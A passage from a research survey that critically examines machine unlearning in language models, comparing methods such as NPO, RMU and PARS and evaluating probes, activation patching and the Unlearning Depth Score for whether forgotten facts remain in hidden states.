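| Method | TOFU, output | TOFU, 64 samples | TOFU, after relearning | MUSE text, after relearning | MUSE questions, after relearning |
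|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | – | – |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | – | – |
| SAM | – | – | – | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 26.8 | 45.3 |

PARS is best or tied for best in each column, but by less than the paper's summary claims. The summary reports perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% cut in leakage over 64 samples, but a drop from 84.3 to 73.7 is a cut of about 13%. It also reports reductions of 61% and 19% relative to SAM after relearning on MUSE, but the figures above give 35% and 10%. After relearning on TOFU, PARS only ties with NPO, the method it builds on. Its clearest gain is in resisting relearning of the news text. PARS preserved retained knowledge about as well as the other methods, and added two hours to training runs that had taken one or two.

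There is further evidence that PARS overshoots. A membership test uses token probabilities to estimate whether a model has trained on a text. On TOFU's forget set, the original model scored −1.8, the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. The paper counts this as a success because lower scores mean less memorisation. But a model retrained without that text would probably assign it a low probability, not an extremely low one. If so, anyone who saw the PARS score could tell that the model had been made to forget the text.

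### A signature of memorisation

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, asked whether hidden states show that a model has memorised a passage, whatever the passage contains. They collected texts that a model can recite, such as the MIT software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each in the same style. They trained a linear probe to tell the memorised texts from the paraphrases, then tested it on a text and paraphrase it hadn't seen. As a baseline, they repeated this with two sets of paraphrases, neither memorised, and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the first.

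The difference, averaged over layers, was 0.35 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B. A Pythia-70M with random weights gave a difference of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same texts, so more than half of the effect doesn't depend on memorisation. The effect peaked at layer 4 of 6 in the trained network, whereas in the random one it peaked at layer 1 and vanished by layer 6.

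The memorised texts were then unlearned in Pythia-70M. The second column shows how much the texts' log-probability per token fell, and the third shows how much of the model's general ability remained, judged by perplexity.

| Method | Forgetting (nats) | Ability kept | Probe accuracy, layer 6 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 100% | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9% | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 38.9% | 0.929 |
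| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0% | 0.857 |
| "I don't know" training | 1.05 | 79.4% | 0.929 |
| Probe-geometry alignment | 3.25 | 88.6% | 1.000 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that unlearning leaves the signature in place, but their table supports this only weakly. RMU caused almost no forgetting, and gradient ascent destroyed the model. The probe may also have had only seven memorised texts and seven paraphrases to classify, since accuracies of 0.857, 0.929 and 1.000 match 12, 13 and 14 correct out of 14. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the best accuracy across layers 2 to 6 was also 0.929. That threshold is strict for a single layer, but it leaves open whether the probe detected any signal in the original model.

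Rupa and Andy got stronger evidence from a small four-layer network, where they had a proper control. They trained one network to memorise nine strings, and a second on the same openings with a new random continuation each time, so that it had nothing to memorise. They then trained the first network to imitate the second one's outputs. It almost completely stopped producing the strings, but its hidden states still differed from the second network's. The probe reached 0.922 on the first network, compared with at most 0.661 on the one that never memorised the strings.

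Their own method, the last row of the table, penalises only the difference between memorised texts and paraphrases along the direction the probe uses, and refits that direction every 25 steps. It forgets more than "I don't know" training with less damage to the model, but it doesn't reliably remove the signature. At layer 6 the new probe got every held-out text wrong, an accuracy of 0.000, and Rupa and Andy point out that anyone could reverse its answers to get them all right. They therefore report the higher of the accuracy and its complement, which is 1.000, whereas an auditor who saw only the 0.000 would have declared the content erased.

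The test's design could also explain the reversal. If training makes the differences between texts and paraphrases cancel out on average, then leaving one pair out makes the average difference among the rest point the opposite way from that pair's, and a probe trained on the rest will misclassify it. This would produce the zero, and reversing the probe would not help with a memorised text from outside the set. A version of the method that averages hidden states over all tokens brought a new linear probe down to 0.548 at layer 3, close to chance. The best nonlinear classifier still reached 0.789 there, and the reading at layer 6 was back at 0.929.

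The signature can show that a model has memorised a licence, but it doesn't reveal the licence's words. It also doesn't carry over to facts learned through fine-tuning. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned a string into Pythia-70M, the probe for naturally memorised texts classified it at chance at almost every layer. Models also learn about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning, which is another reason not to assume that results on TOFU hold for knowledge from pretraining.

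### Leaks, learning and use

The held-out questions in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* stop the probe from repeating a memorised answer, but on TOFU the training questions may still reveal information about the test answers. A random 80–20 split puts about 16 of each author's 20 questions in training and 4 in the test, and the paper does not mention splitting by author. The question usually names the author, so any hidden state that encodes the name lets the probe connect it with what it learned about that author in training. A probe that has seen an author's genre and two of her book titles can make a good guess at the answer to another question about her. Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to patching, where the receiving model may complete a fact it already knows.

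The probe has ample capacity to learn such connections. The output layer of Llama-3.2-1B has about 263 million weights, and the TOFU probe trained on 320 answers. Holding out whole authors would be a simple test. If the probe can still predict the birthplace of an author absent from its training questions, the information came from the model.

Even then, a model can answer some questions correctly without remembering the author. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a TOFU model retrained without the forget set often answers questions about it correctly, including some whose answers are hard to guess. The invented authors resemble each other, so a model can learn from the other 180 what such answers look like. These correct answers matter because the scores fall in a narrow range. The original model's outputs scored 26.7,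 and those of NPO, SimNPO and RMU scored between 15.6 and 18.6. With 80 test questions, chance alone moves a score of 20 by 4 or 5 points.

The model may also not use the content that a probe can read. Rupa and Andy removed the direction their probe used at layer 4 of Pythia-70M. The signature at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the texts, with a loss of at most 0.116 nats per token. The feature they could read was mostly not the one that produced the text. This distinction hardly matters to an attacker with the weights, who needs only a working probe. But it matters for the late-layer account, because a probe can show that earlier layers still hold the answer without showing that the late layers keep it out of the output.

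Most of these difficulties would shrink if researchers ran the same probe on a retrained model.

| Study | Reading method | Same reading on a model that never learned the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues | Linear and unsupervised probes | No |
| Łucki and colleagues | Logit lens | No |
| *Do LLMs Really Forget?* | Generative probe | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Logit lens | Yes, on TOFU |
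| Rupa and Andy, four-layer network | Probe for memorisation | Yes |
| Rupa and Andy, pretrained models | Probe for memorisation | No, only a network with random weights |

Leaked questions, guessable answers and what the probe itself learns would also raise the retrained model's score, and Yong and colleagues' image-classifier results show how high that score can be. Without a comparison to that model, the generative probes show that hidden states support better answers than the outputs give, but not how much of the improvement comes from knowledge that unlearning should have removed.

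There is normally no retrained model for WMDP and Harry Potter. A partial substitute would be to train the same probe on questions about something the model cannot have learned, such as a novel published after its training data ended, and measure how often the probe is right.

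## Moving hidden states between models to locate forgetting

Activation patching tests what a model's own later layers do with a hidden state, which similarity scores and probes do not. Researchers run a model on a prompt, replace the hidden state at one layer with a state from another run, let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the standard version, in which both runs use the same model and only the prompt differs. To study unlearning, researchers usually keep the prompt fixed and move the state between two models.

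Transferring hidden states between models can fail even when their representations are similar. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports such a failure with hidden states translated from one model to another. Xiang and colleagues found high similarity up to about layer 19 of 28, but that does not show whether those layers still deliver the forgotten answer.

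What a successful transfer means depends on which model supplies the state and which receives it.

| State comes from | State goes into | If the answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Unlearned model | The unlearned model's later layers can still decode the answer |
| Unlearned model | Original model | The unlearned model's state still holds enough for the original's later layers to produce the answer |
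| Original model | Retrained model | The state supplies the missing fact, and the later layers can decode it without having learned it |

### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) moved activations from the original model into the unlearned one. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, which have 32 layers each. For each model, they used DPO and GradDiff to unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, Star Wars and eBay, training on passages like those the models had seen in pretraining.

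Their experiment rests on a common view of the feed-forward network as a memory. Its first part compares the incoming hidden state with many stored patterns and gives each one a coefficient mᵢ. Its second part holds a value vector vᵢ for each pattern, and the output is the weighted sum Σ mᵢvᵢ. On this view the value vectors store the facts and the coefficients determine which facts the model retrieves. Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients, or the information that attention brings in. Hong and colleagues restored each of these to its original value, in windows of five consecutive layers, and calculated

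recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring),

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's token scores, averaged over the next 30 tokens. A recovery of 1 means the original scores are back, and 0 means that restoring the part made no difference. In a second version they kept the other two parts at their unlearned values, so that a restored part could not improve the others further along.

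| Restored part | Recovery, other parts free to respond | Recovery, other parts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 and 0.4 in the two models | About 0.08 (Llama) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | Above 0.9 | – |

Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning changes how the model retrieves stored knowledge, mainly by altering the coefficients in the last few layers, and leaves the knowledge itself in place. Their conclusion became one of the main early arguments for the late-layer account.

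The value-vector result shows that changes to those vectors do not explain why the models stopped answering. Whether the knowledge is untouched depends on whether facts are stored only in those vectors. The patterns in the first part of the network link a question to a value vector, and a model that has lost this link has arguably lost the fact.

The coefficient result is weaker than it looks because the restored coefficients came from a run of the original model, which had already retrieved the answer by layer 30 of 32. Restoring them therefore put the answer back in. If unlearning had destroyed the fact in layer 10, the coefficients in layer 31 would also have been wrong, and restoring them would have helped just as much. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues more generally that activation patching finds where information takes effect, but finding the weights responsible requires a different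 experiment.

The attention results suggest that some late-layer coefficients changed because the inputs to those layers had changed, and not only because training had altered the layers' own weights. Most of the gain from restoring attention disappeared when the coefficients were kept from changing in response, so restoring attention had worked mainly by correcting the coefficients in later layers.

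Hong and colleagues left the output layer out of the experiment because its weights had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original weights. They acknowledge that such a small change might still matter. They also found that, as training went on, answers to unrelated questions changed along with answers about the forgotten concept. They had predicted this from the late coefficients, but any poorly targeted edit would have the same effect.

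### When the retrained model recovers too

A retrained model would show how much recovery to expect when nothing is left to recover. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, included one. They used ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer pretrained on the large image collection ImageNet-21K, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then made it forget birds or gas pumps. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features from a large set, gave them the features that respond mainly to the forgotten class. If such a feature has the value o in the original model and u in the unlearned one, they replaced u with

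u + 10(o − u)

and let the unlearned model finish. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class after this change, in percent. Before it, none of these models scored above 6%.

| Method | CIFAR-10, layer 8 of 12 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | ImageNette, layer 8 of 12 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 95.70 | 99.60 | 99.40 | 43.44 | 84.83 | 98.97 |
| Random labels | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4.30 | 82.82 | 99.76 |
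| SCRUB | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 95.87 |
| SalUn | 63.30 | 72.80 | 96.30 | 33.17 | 97.14 | 100.00 |
| EU-K | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress the class at the decision boundary and preserve its features in the intermediate layers. But the retrained model recovers as well as most of the unlearned ones. They attribute this to pretraining, which retraining did not undo, and they may be partly right. A simpler explanation is that the original model supplies the class information. Recovery would then show that the later layers can use bird features when they receive them, but it would be weak evidence that the unlearned model still produces those features.

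The factor of ten adds to the problem because it pushes the model strongly towards the class more than it restores the original features. If a feature has the value 2 in the original model and 1.5 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 6.5, more than three times its original value.

The formula also gives the wrong result in the case that matters most for the late-layer account. It adds a multiple of the difference between the two models, so if unlearning left the features at layer 8 exactly as they were, the formula adds nothing, accuracy stays at zero, and the preserved features count as deleted. This may have happened with EU-K, which Jang and colleagues present as the clearest case of deletion. In its original design, EU-K freezes the earlier layers, resets the last K and retrains them on the retain set. The paper does not give K, but if layers 8 to 10 were frozen, EU-K preserved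 the class features better than any other method in the table. By the same reasoning, the other methods' high scores imply that their features at these layers changed at least somewhat.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, show another way to misread recovery. They trained a tiny autoencoder to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop outputting one feature, B. Two repairs raised B's output. Restoring the output's original offset increased its AUC for detecting B from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815. Taking the absolute value of the score before the final cutoff also raised the output, but the AUC was 0.159 because the output rose more when B was absent. Detecting this false recovery required testing inputs without B. Jang and colleagues report restored accuracy only for the forgotten class, so their results lack this check.

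The same small model is artificial, but it directly shows what an output loss does when it can train the features. With the encoder frozen, B's feature survived by construction. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, the strength of B's feature fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Training only the other 15 outputs was enough to weaken B's feature, because it interfered with them. More flexible probes still found traces of B, so the erasure was incomplete.

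### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues move the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model, which avoids giving the unlearned model the answer. Their Unlearning Depth Score compares the damage this does with the damage done by a retrained model's states. They developed the score on TOFU, mainly with Llama-3.2-1B, whose 16 layers they number from 0 to 15.

Each true answer has an opening, such as "predominantly writes in the genre of", and an entity that states the fact, such as "historical fiction". The models process the question and the whole true answer in one pass, so they predict each token of the entity from the correct text before it. Let sₜ be the log-probability that the original model gives to the t-th of the entity's T tokens.

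In the first stage, Lee and colleagues take the retrained model's hidden states at layer ℓ, at the positions that predict the entity, and put them into the original model at the same places. If rₜ(ℓ) is the new log-probability, the baseline loss is

B(ℓ) = (1/T) Σₜ (sₜ − rₜ(ℓ)).

A large B(ℓ) means that the original model's state at that layer contains information about the answer that the retrained model's state lacks. Only layers with B(ℓ) above 0.05 count. On average, 10.9 of the 16 layers meet this threshold, and six of the 400 questions are excluded because none of their layers meets it.

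The second stage repeats the transfer with the unlearned model's states. If uₜ(ℓ) is the resulting log-probability, then

U(ℓ) = (1/T) Σₜ (sₜ − uₜ(ℓ)).

The ratio E(ℓ) = U(ℓ)/B(ℓ), cut off below 0 and above 1, is the share of the layer's content that unlearning removed. The score for one question weights each layer by its baseline,

score = Σ B(ℓ)E(ℓ) / Σ B(ℓ),

and the model's score is the average over questions. A score of 0 means that the unlearned states work as well as the original ones, and 1 that they do at least as much damage as the retrained model's.

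The paper prints every second layer for the "historical fiction" question, after preference training towards "I don't know".

| Layer (0 to 15) | Baseline loss B | Loss with unlearned state U | Ratio E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |
| Sum | 4.249 | 0.862 | 0.20 |

The unlearned state made the answer slightly more likely at layer 7, where the measured loss was −0.059, so the cutoff sets that loss to 0. Dividing 0.862 by 4.249 gives 0.20. Including the other layers gives 0.209, far below the logit lens's 0.80.

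This example fits neither account well. Only the normalisation and the output layer remain after layer 15, yet using the unlearned model's state there lowers the answer's log-probability by just 0.436 nats per token. The answer keeps about 65% of its original probability per token, compared with 18% with the retrained model's state. So the middle layers had not lost the fact and the late layers had not blocked it, at least at the positions that Lee and colleagues tested. Training had taught the model to begin its reply with "I don't know", but the test starts after the true opening of the answer. The suppression therefore probably depends more on the position in the reply than on the depth in the network.

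Freely generated answers show a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues asked models for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, the retrained model invented one, while models unlearned with SimNPO and RMU worded the sentence differently from the training answer and then gave the true name, Hina Ameen. Unlearning had made the training sentence less likely, but the models could still produce the name after different wording.

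Despite the word "depth" in its name, the score mostly reflects the late layers, because the baseline grows towards the output and gives them more weight in the average. In the printed rows, layers 11, 13 and 15 carry 91% of the weight, so unlearning that removed the answer completely from those layers and left layers 7 and 9 untouched would score 0.91. A low score is therefore evidence that the content survived even in the late layers, but a high score is compatible with the late-layer account. Testing that account requires the ratios for each layer, which the paper prints for only one example.

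### Comparison with other measures

Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 other measures. To test faithfulness, they checked how well each measure separates 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. To test robustness, they took 150 models unlearned with eight methods and applied either 4-bit quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, or one epoch of relearning. They excluded models that had lost more than a fifth of their general ability or that the measure did not class as unlearned. A robust measure should barely change after quantisation, and after relearning it should change as much as it does for the retrained model.

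| Measure | Faithfulness (AUC) | Stability under quantisation | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

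CKA has the worst overall score of all 20 measures, at 0.051. This somewhat exaggerates its weakness, because the overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to its lowest component, and CKA fails almost completely under relearning. But its faithfulness is also poor, at 0.648 where chance is 0.5. Lee and colleagues compared each model with a retrained one, as Yong and colleagues recommend, so the choice of reference does not explain the poor result. How similarly two models arrange their hidden states evidently has little to do with whether either contains a particular fact. This weakens any argument for the late-layer account that relies on similarity curves.

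Averaged over many questions, patching does only modestly better than simpler measures. Extraction strength, which came third, does almost as well using only the model's outputs. It measures how little of the true answer a model needs to see before it completes the rest correctly. Patching's advantage is clearest on single examples, where the logit lens can be badly wrong.

A further check used models trained on only part of the forget set. In the 1B model, the score was 0.153 when training left out a tenth of it and 0.496 when training left out half. The 3B and 8B models gave similar results. The check supports the scale, but it also means that a score of 0.5 could come from losing half of the facts completely or from losing half of the content of every fact.

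### Differences between methods, settings and questions

A threshold of 0.77 best separates models trained with the forget set from models trained without it. The table gives the score for each method's best configuration, which Lee and colleagues chose using other measures of forgetting, privacy and general ability. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own outputs with the true token's score lowered, and AltPO trains it to prefer an invented but plausible answer to the true one. IdkNLL trains the model directly to answer "I don't know", and IdkDPO does so through preference training.

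| Method | Unlearning Depth Score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 |
| AltPO | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | 0.686 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | 0.251 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the threshold, and UNDIAL's result is hard to trust. UNDIAL scored 0.091 on a combined membership test, where 1 means its outputs look like the retrained model's. The Unlearning Depth Score is capped at 1, which hides overshooting, so UNDIAL may have distorted the answers' hidden states rather than moved them to where retraining would have put them.

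What each loss trains partly explains the order of the other methods. IdkNLL never trains against the true answer, so a model that has read the true opening of the answer can continue as before. IdkDPO also lowers the true answer's probability, and it scores much higher. AltPO uses the same preference objective as IdkDPO but replaces the fact with a different one, which requires a change at the scored tokens.

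The settings matter as much as the method. When Lee and colleagues used their score to help choose configurations, they selected a higher learning rate for NPO, 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and its score rose from 0.619 to 0.818, crossing the threshold. Two papers could therefore both test NPO on TOFU and reach opposite conclusions about whether it erases anything. IdkNLL's score also varied with its settings, from 0.039 to 0.253.

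Scores differ between questions within one model, too. The next table is for a single model trained with IdkNLL.

| Type of answer | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| All | 361 | 0.076 |

The yes-or-no questions make up 6% of the total but contribute nearly half of the average. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes" and so changes deeper layers, while it is unrelated in meaning to a name or a title. Position is a simpler explanation. In a yes-or-no answer, the entity is the first word, which is where training put "I don't know". Most other answers have an opening before the entity, and the test supplies that opening. Measuring yes-or-no answers with a neutral opening before them would help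 separate these explanations.

A statement such as "unlearning leaves the middle layers intact" is therefore too general to be true or false unless it specifies the method, the learning rate, the type of question and the position in the answer. Even then, the evidence from this score comes from one benchmark about fictional authors, and the comparison of methods used only one model, with a billion parameters.

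### A recipient that never learned the fact

Kim and colleagues argue that in many patching studies, restoring a hidden state can bring back an answer that the state doesn't contain, because the model already has the fact in its weights. In a well-known earlier experiment, researchers ran a model on "The Space Needle is located in", added noise to the words that name the subject, and then restored clean hidden states until "Seattle" came back. The restored state might have contained only a hint about the subject, and the later layers could have supplied the city.

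In their own experiment, the recipient model was never trained on the fact. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on all of TOFU, and trained a second copy, the retrained model, without the forget set's ten authors. The retrained model read a question and the correct answer up to some token, and they replaced its hidden state at the final position, a vector of 4,096 numbers, with the first model's state from the same layer. The retrained model already predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly without this replacement, since many of them are ordinary words that are easy to guess. Replacing that one vector raised its accuracy to 100%.

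Success at the last layer would be unremarkable, because only the normalisation and the output layer remain and the vector already favours the right token. The more interesting result is how early the transfer starts to work. For each token t that the retrained model could not predict alone, after the preceding text x, Kim and colleagues define the boundary between formation and readout as

ℓ*(x) = the earliest layer ℓ such that the transfer produces t at layer ℓ and at every later layer.

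From this layer on, even a model that never learned the fact can produce the right token from the hidden state. This starting layer varied widely between tokens.

A retrained model can read out the forgotten answers well when it receives them in transferred hidden states, so unlearning that damages late-layer readout differs from retraining, regardless of its effect on the outputs. To match retraining, unlearning has to stop the answer from forming. Kim and colleagues base a training method on this conclusion.

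The same late layers can also read out the answer to one question and form the answer to another. Suppose one answer forms by layer 15 of 32 and another only at layer 28. Changing layers 21 to 32 then disrupts the readout of the first answer but the formation of the second. This edit would suppress one fact and perhaps erase the other, so an average over questions could hide both effects.

The transferred states came from the original model before any unlearning, so the result describes how a model produces an answer but does not show which part of that process gradient ascent or NPO disturbs.

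### How far the baseline answers the objection

The objection applies to the Unlearning Depth Score because its recipient has learned the facts, but the first stage answers much of it. In the "historical fiction" example, putting the retrained model's state into layers 0 to 4 had almost no effect, although that model had not been trained on the author. The original model's later layers could still attend to the author's name and retrieve the genre. Without a baseline, layers 0 to 4 would appear to contain the answer whatever state they held. The threshold of 0.05 excludes them, and in the remaining layers the baseline shows how much the recipient can recover when the state contains nothing about the author.

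The score could be low even if the answer is gone from the unlearned model's state. The state might no longer contain "historical fiction" but still identify the author as someone the model has learned about, which a retrained model's state would not do. The original model's later layers could use this to look up the genre. Putting the unlearned model's states into the retrained model would show whether the answer itself remains in them, because the retrained model has no genre to look up. Neither paper reports this experiment, though Lee and colleagues' setup includes both models.

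Without a retrained model, as with WMDP, only the second stage can run. Lee and colleagues show that their 150 models rank almost identically with or without the first stage, with a rank correlation of 0.994. This is partly expected, since the baseline for a given question and layer is the same for all 150. The second stage can therefore rank methods on hazardous knowledge, but it can't identify the layers at which the recipient merely fills in the answer itself, or measure how close any method comes to retraining.

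The opposite error is to count damage as erasure. A patched model can behave unlike either of the models it combines. *Represented but misread* (2026), which is not about unlearning, swapped hidden states between base models and their fine-tuned versions. For the Apertus model, the base version scored 0.43 on the paper's measure and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04. Moving states from the fine-tuned version into the base version at one layer lowered the score to −0.48, well below that of either version. RMU's displaced states could likewise make the original model fail the question, so RMU's score of 0.667 may overstate how much it removed.

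Lee and colleagues recommend measuring general ability alongside the score, which would detect widespread damage but not damage limited to the forgotten topic. A closer control would transfer the unlearned model's states for retained questions about similar authors. If those answers also fail, the original model has difficulty decoding the states themselves, so failure on the forget set is poor evidence of erasure.

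## Unlearning confined to chosen layers

Researchers can choose in advance which layers to target, either by training only those layers or by applying the unlearning loss to a certain layer's hidden states. If common methods change the late layers but don't need to, unlearning in other layers should suppress the outputs equally well and might leave less of the content in the model.

These experiments involve three depths that are easy to confuse: where the loss applies (the outputs or one layer's hidden states), which layers' weights are trained, and where researchers measure the effect. A loss on the hidden state after layer 31 of 32 can change the weights of the first 31 layers, whereas training only layers 29 to 31 leaves the hidden states after the first 28 layers unchanged. Two methods that both "act on layer 31" can therefore differ in whether they change early features.

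### Training the layers that look up facts

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work that divides factual recall into two stages, which Guo and colleagues call fact lookup and attribute extraction. When a model processes an athlete's name, for example, early feed-forward networks add information about the athlete's sport to the hidden state at the name. Later attention heads and feed-forward networks then carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues expected that training the lookup layers would remove a fact however the question was worded, while training the extraction layers would block only one route to it.

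To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict whether each of 1,567 athletes plays basketball, baseball or football. Probe accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B (28 layers) and over layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Llama-3-8B (32 layers), so they chose the feed-forward networks in these layers. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected probe accuracy, but the researchers left them out because attention heads may have other functions too.

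A second dataset, CounterFact, has too many different answers for such a probe, so they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They first found the components that directly affect the score of the right answer and then the feed-forward networks that act through those components.

For comparison, they selected components with causal tracing and attribution patching, which measure only how much each component affects the output. Attribution patching mostly selected later feed-forward networks, and causal tracing did so in some models. The lookup, output-based and random selections all contained the same number of weights. In one experiment, the task was to unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy in percent.

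| Weights trained | Basketball players, original wording | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward networks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
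| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

With the original wording, training the lookup layers and training the components chosen by attribution patching look equally successful, but the second model still answers most of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the whole model also works well, with 19.6% of these questions answered correctly against 11.0% for the lookup layers. If the questions had the same four options as in the paper's other sports tests, both scores are below the 25% that guessing would give. The forget set contains every basketball player, so a model can pass by never answering "basketball", without forgetting anything about individual athletes.

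Guo and colleagues used a harder task that avoids this shortcut. They picked 16 or 64 athletes at random and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each. After training in the lookup layers, the models chose the wrong sport on multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than after training elsewhere. This task is editing rather than unlearning, since a retrained model would have no reason to prefer the false answer.

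They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the components chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% after lookup editing. If the 20% is an accuracy, it is below the one in three expected from guessing, so the lookup-edited models probably still preferred the false sports. More importantly, according to an appendix, training the whole model, all the feed-forward networks or a random selection was competitive with lookup editing. The relearning result is therefore good evidence against choosing layers by causal tracing, but weak evidence for restricting training to lookup layers. On CounterFact, no model relearned more than 7% of the held-out facts, too little to distinguish the methods.

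Probes gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sports they had not edited, so the probes could not learn the forgotten answers. After output-based edits, the probes identified the true sport of the edited athletes with almost 100% accuracy at some early layers. After lookup edits, their accuracy was much lower and fell to zero in later layers. Part of this difference follows from the design, because an edit cannot change hidden states in earlier layers. Again, training the whole model did about as well as lookup editing in one of the three models, Gemma-2-9B.

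The late-layer account is about ordinary unlearning, which trains every layer. Guo and colleagues argue that unrestricted edits also target extraction more than lookup. To test this, they trained a mask that sets about 6 million weights to zero. When the mask could remove weights anywhere in the model, it removed 1.3% of those in the extraction attention heads, 0.12% of those in the extraction feed-forward networks, and 0.10% of those in the lookup networks. The difference is large only for the attention heads. When the mask could remove only feed-forward weights, it removed slightly more from lookup (0.15%) than from extraction (0.13%). Deleting weights may also work differently from training them, so these results only weakly support the late-layer account.

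Researchers had already argued that causal tracing doesn't help decide which layer to edit, and Guo and colleagues agree. But the path patching they used on CounterFact is, like causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. The usefulness of activation patching evidently depends on whether researchers trace effects on the output or on the information that later components use.

### Why RMU weakens with depth

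RMU applies its loss to hidden states, so researchers have to choose a layer for it. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

E‖h(x_F) − cu‖² + αE‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖².

Here h is the hidden state after the chosen layer l, h₀ is the original model's hidden state there, and x_F and x_R are texts from the forget and retain sets. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, c sets the target's length, and α is the weight on preserving retained text. Training changes layers l − 2, l − 1 and l.

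In the 32-layer Zephyr-7B, with the scaling coefficient c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked when the unlearning layer l was from 3 to 10 but not when it was from 11 to 31. In the early layers, the hidden states for forget-set text were shorter than 6.5 and lengthened towards it during training. In the middle and late layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length stayed the same during training, and the loss did not converge.

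An invented example suggests why. Suppose a hidden state has length 20 and is at right angles to u, and the target is 6.5u. If the trained layers add 6.5u, the squared distance to the target falls only from 442 to 400, and the new state has a cosine of 0.31 with u. To get closer, the layers would have to cancel the original 20 units, many of which came from earlier, frozen layers. If the target has length 100 instead, adding 100u cuts the squared distance from 10,400 to 400 and gives a cosine of 0.98. The original content remains but is small compared with the random vector.

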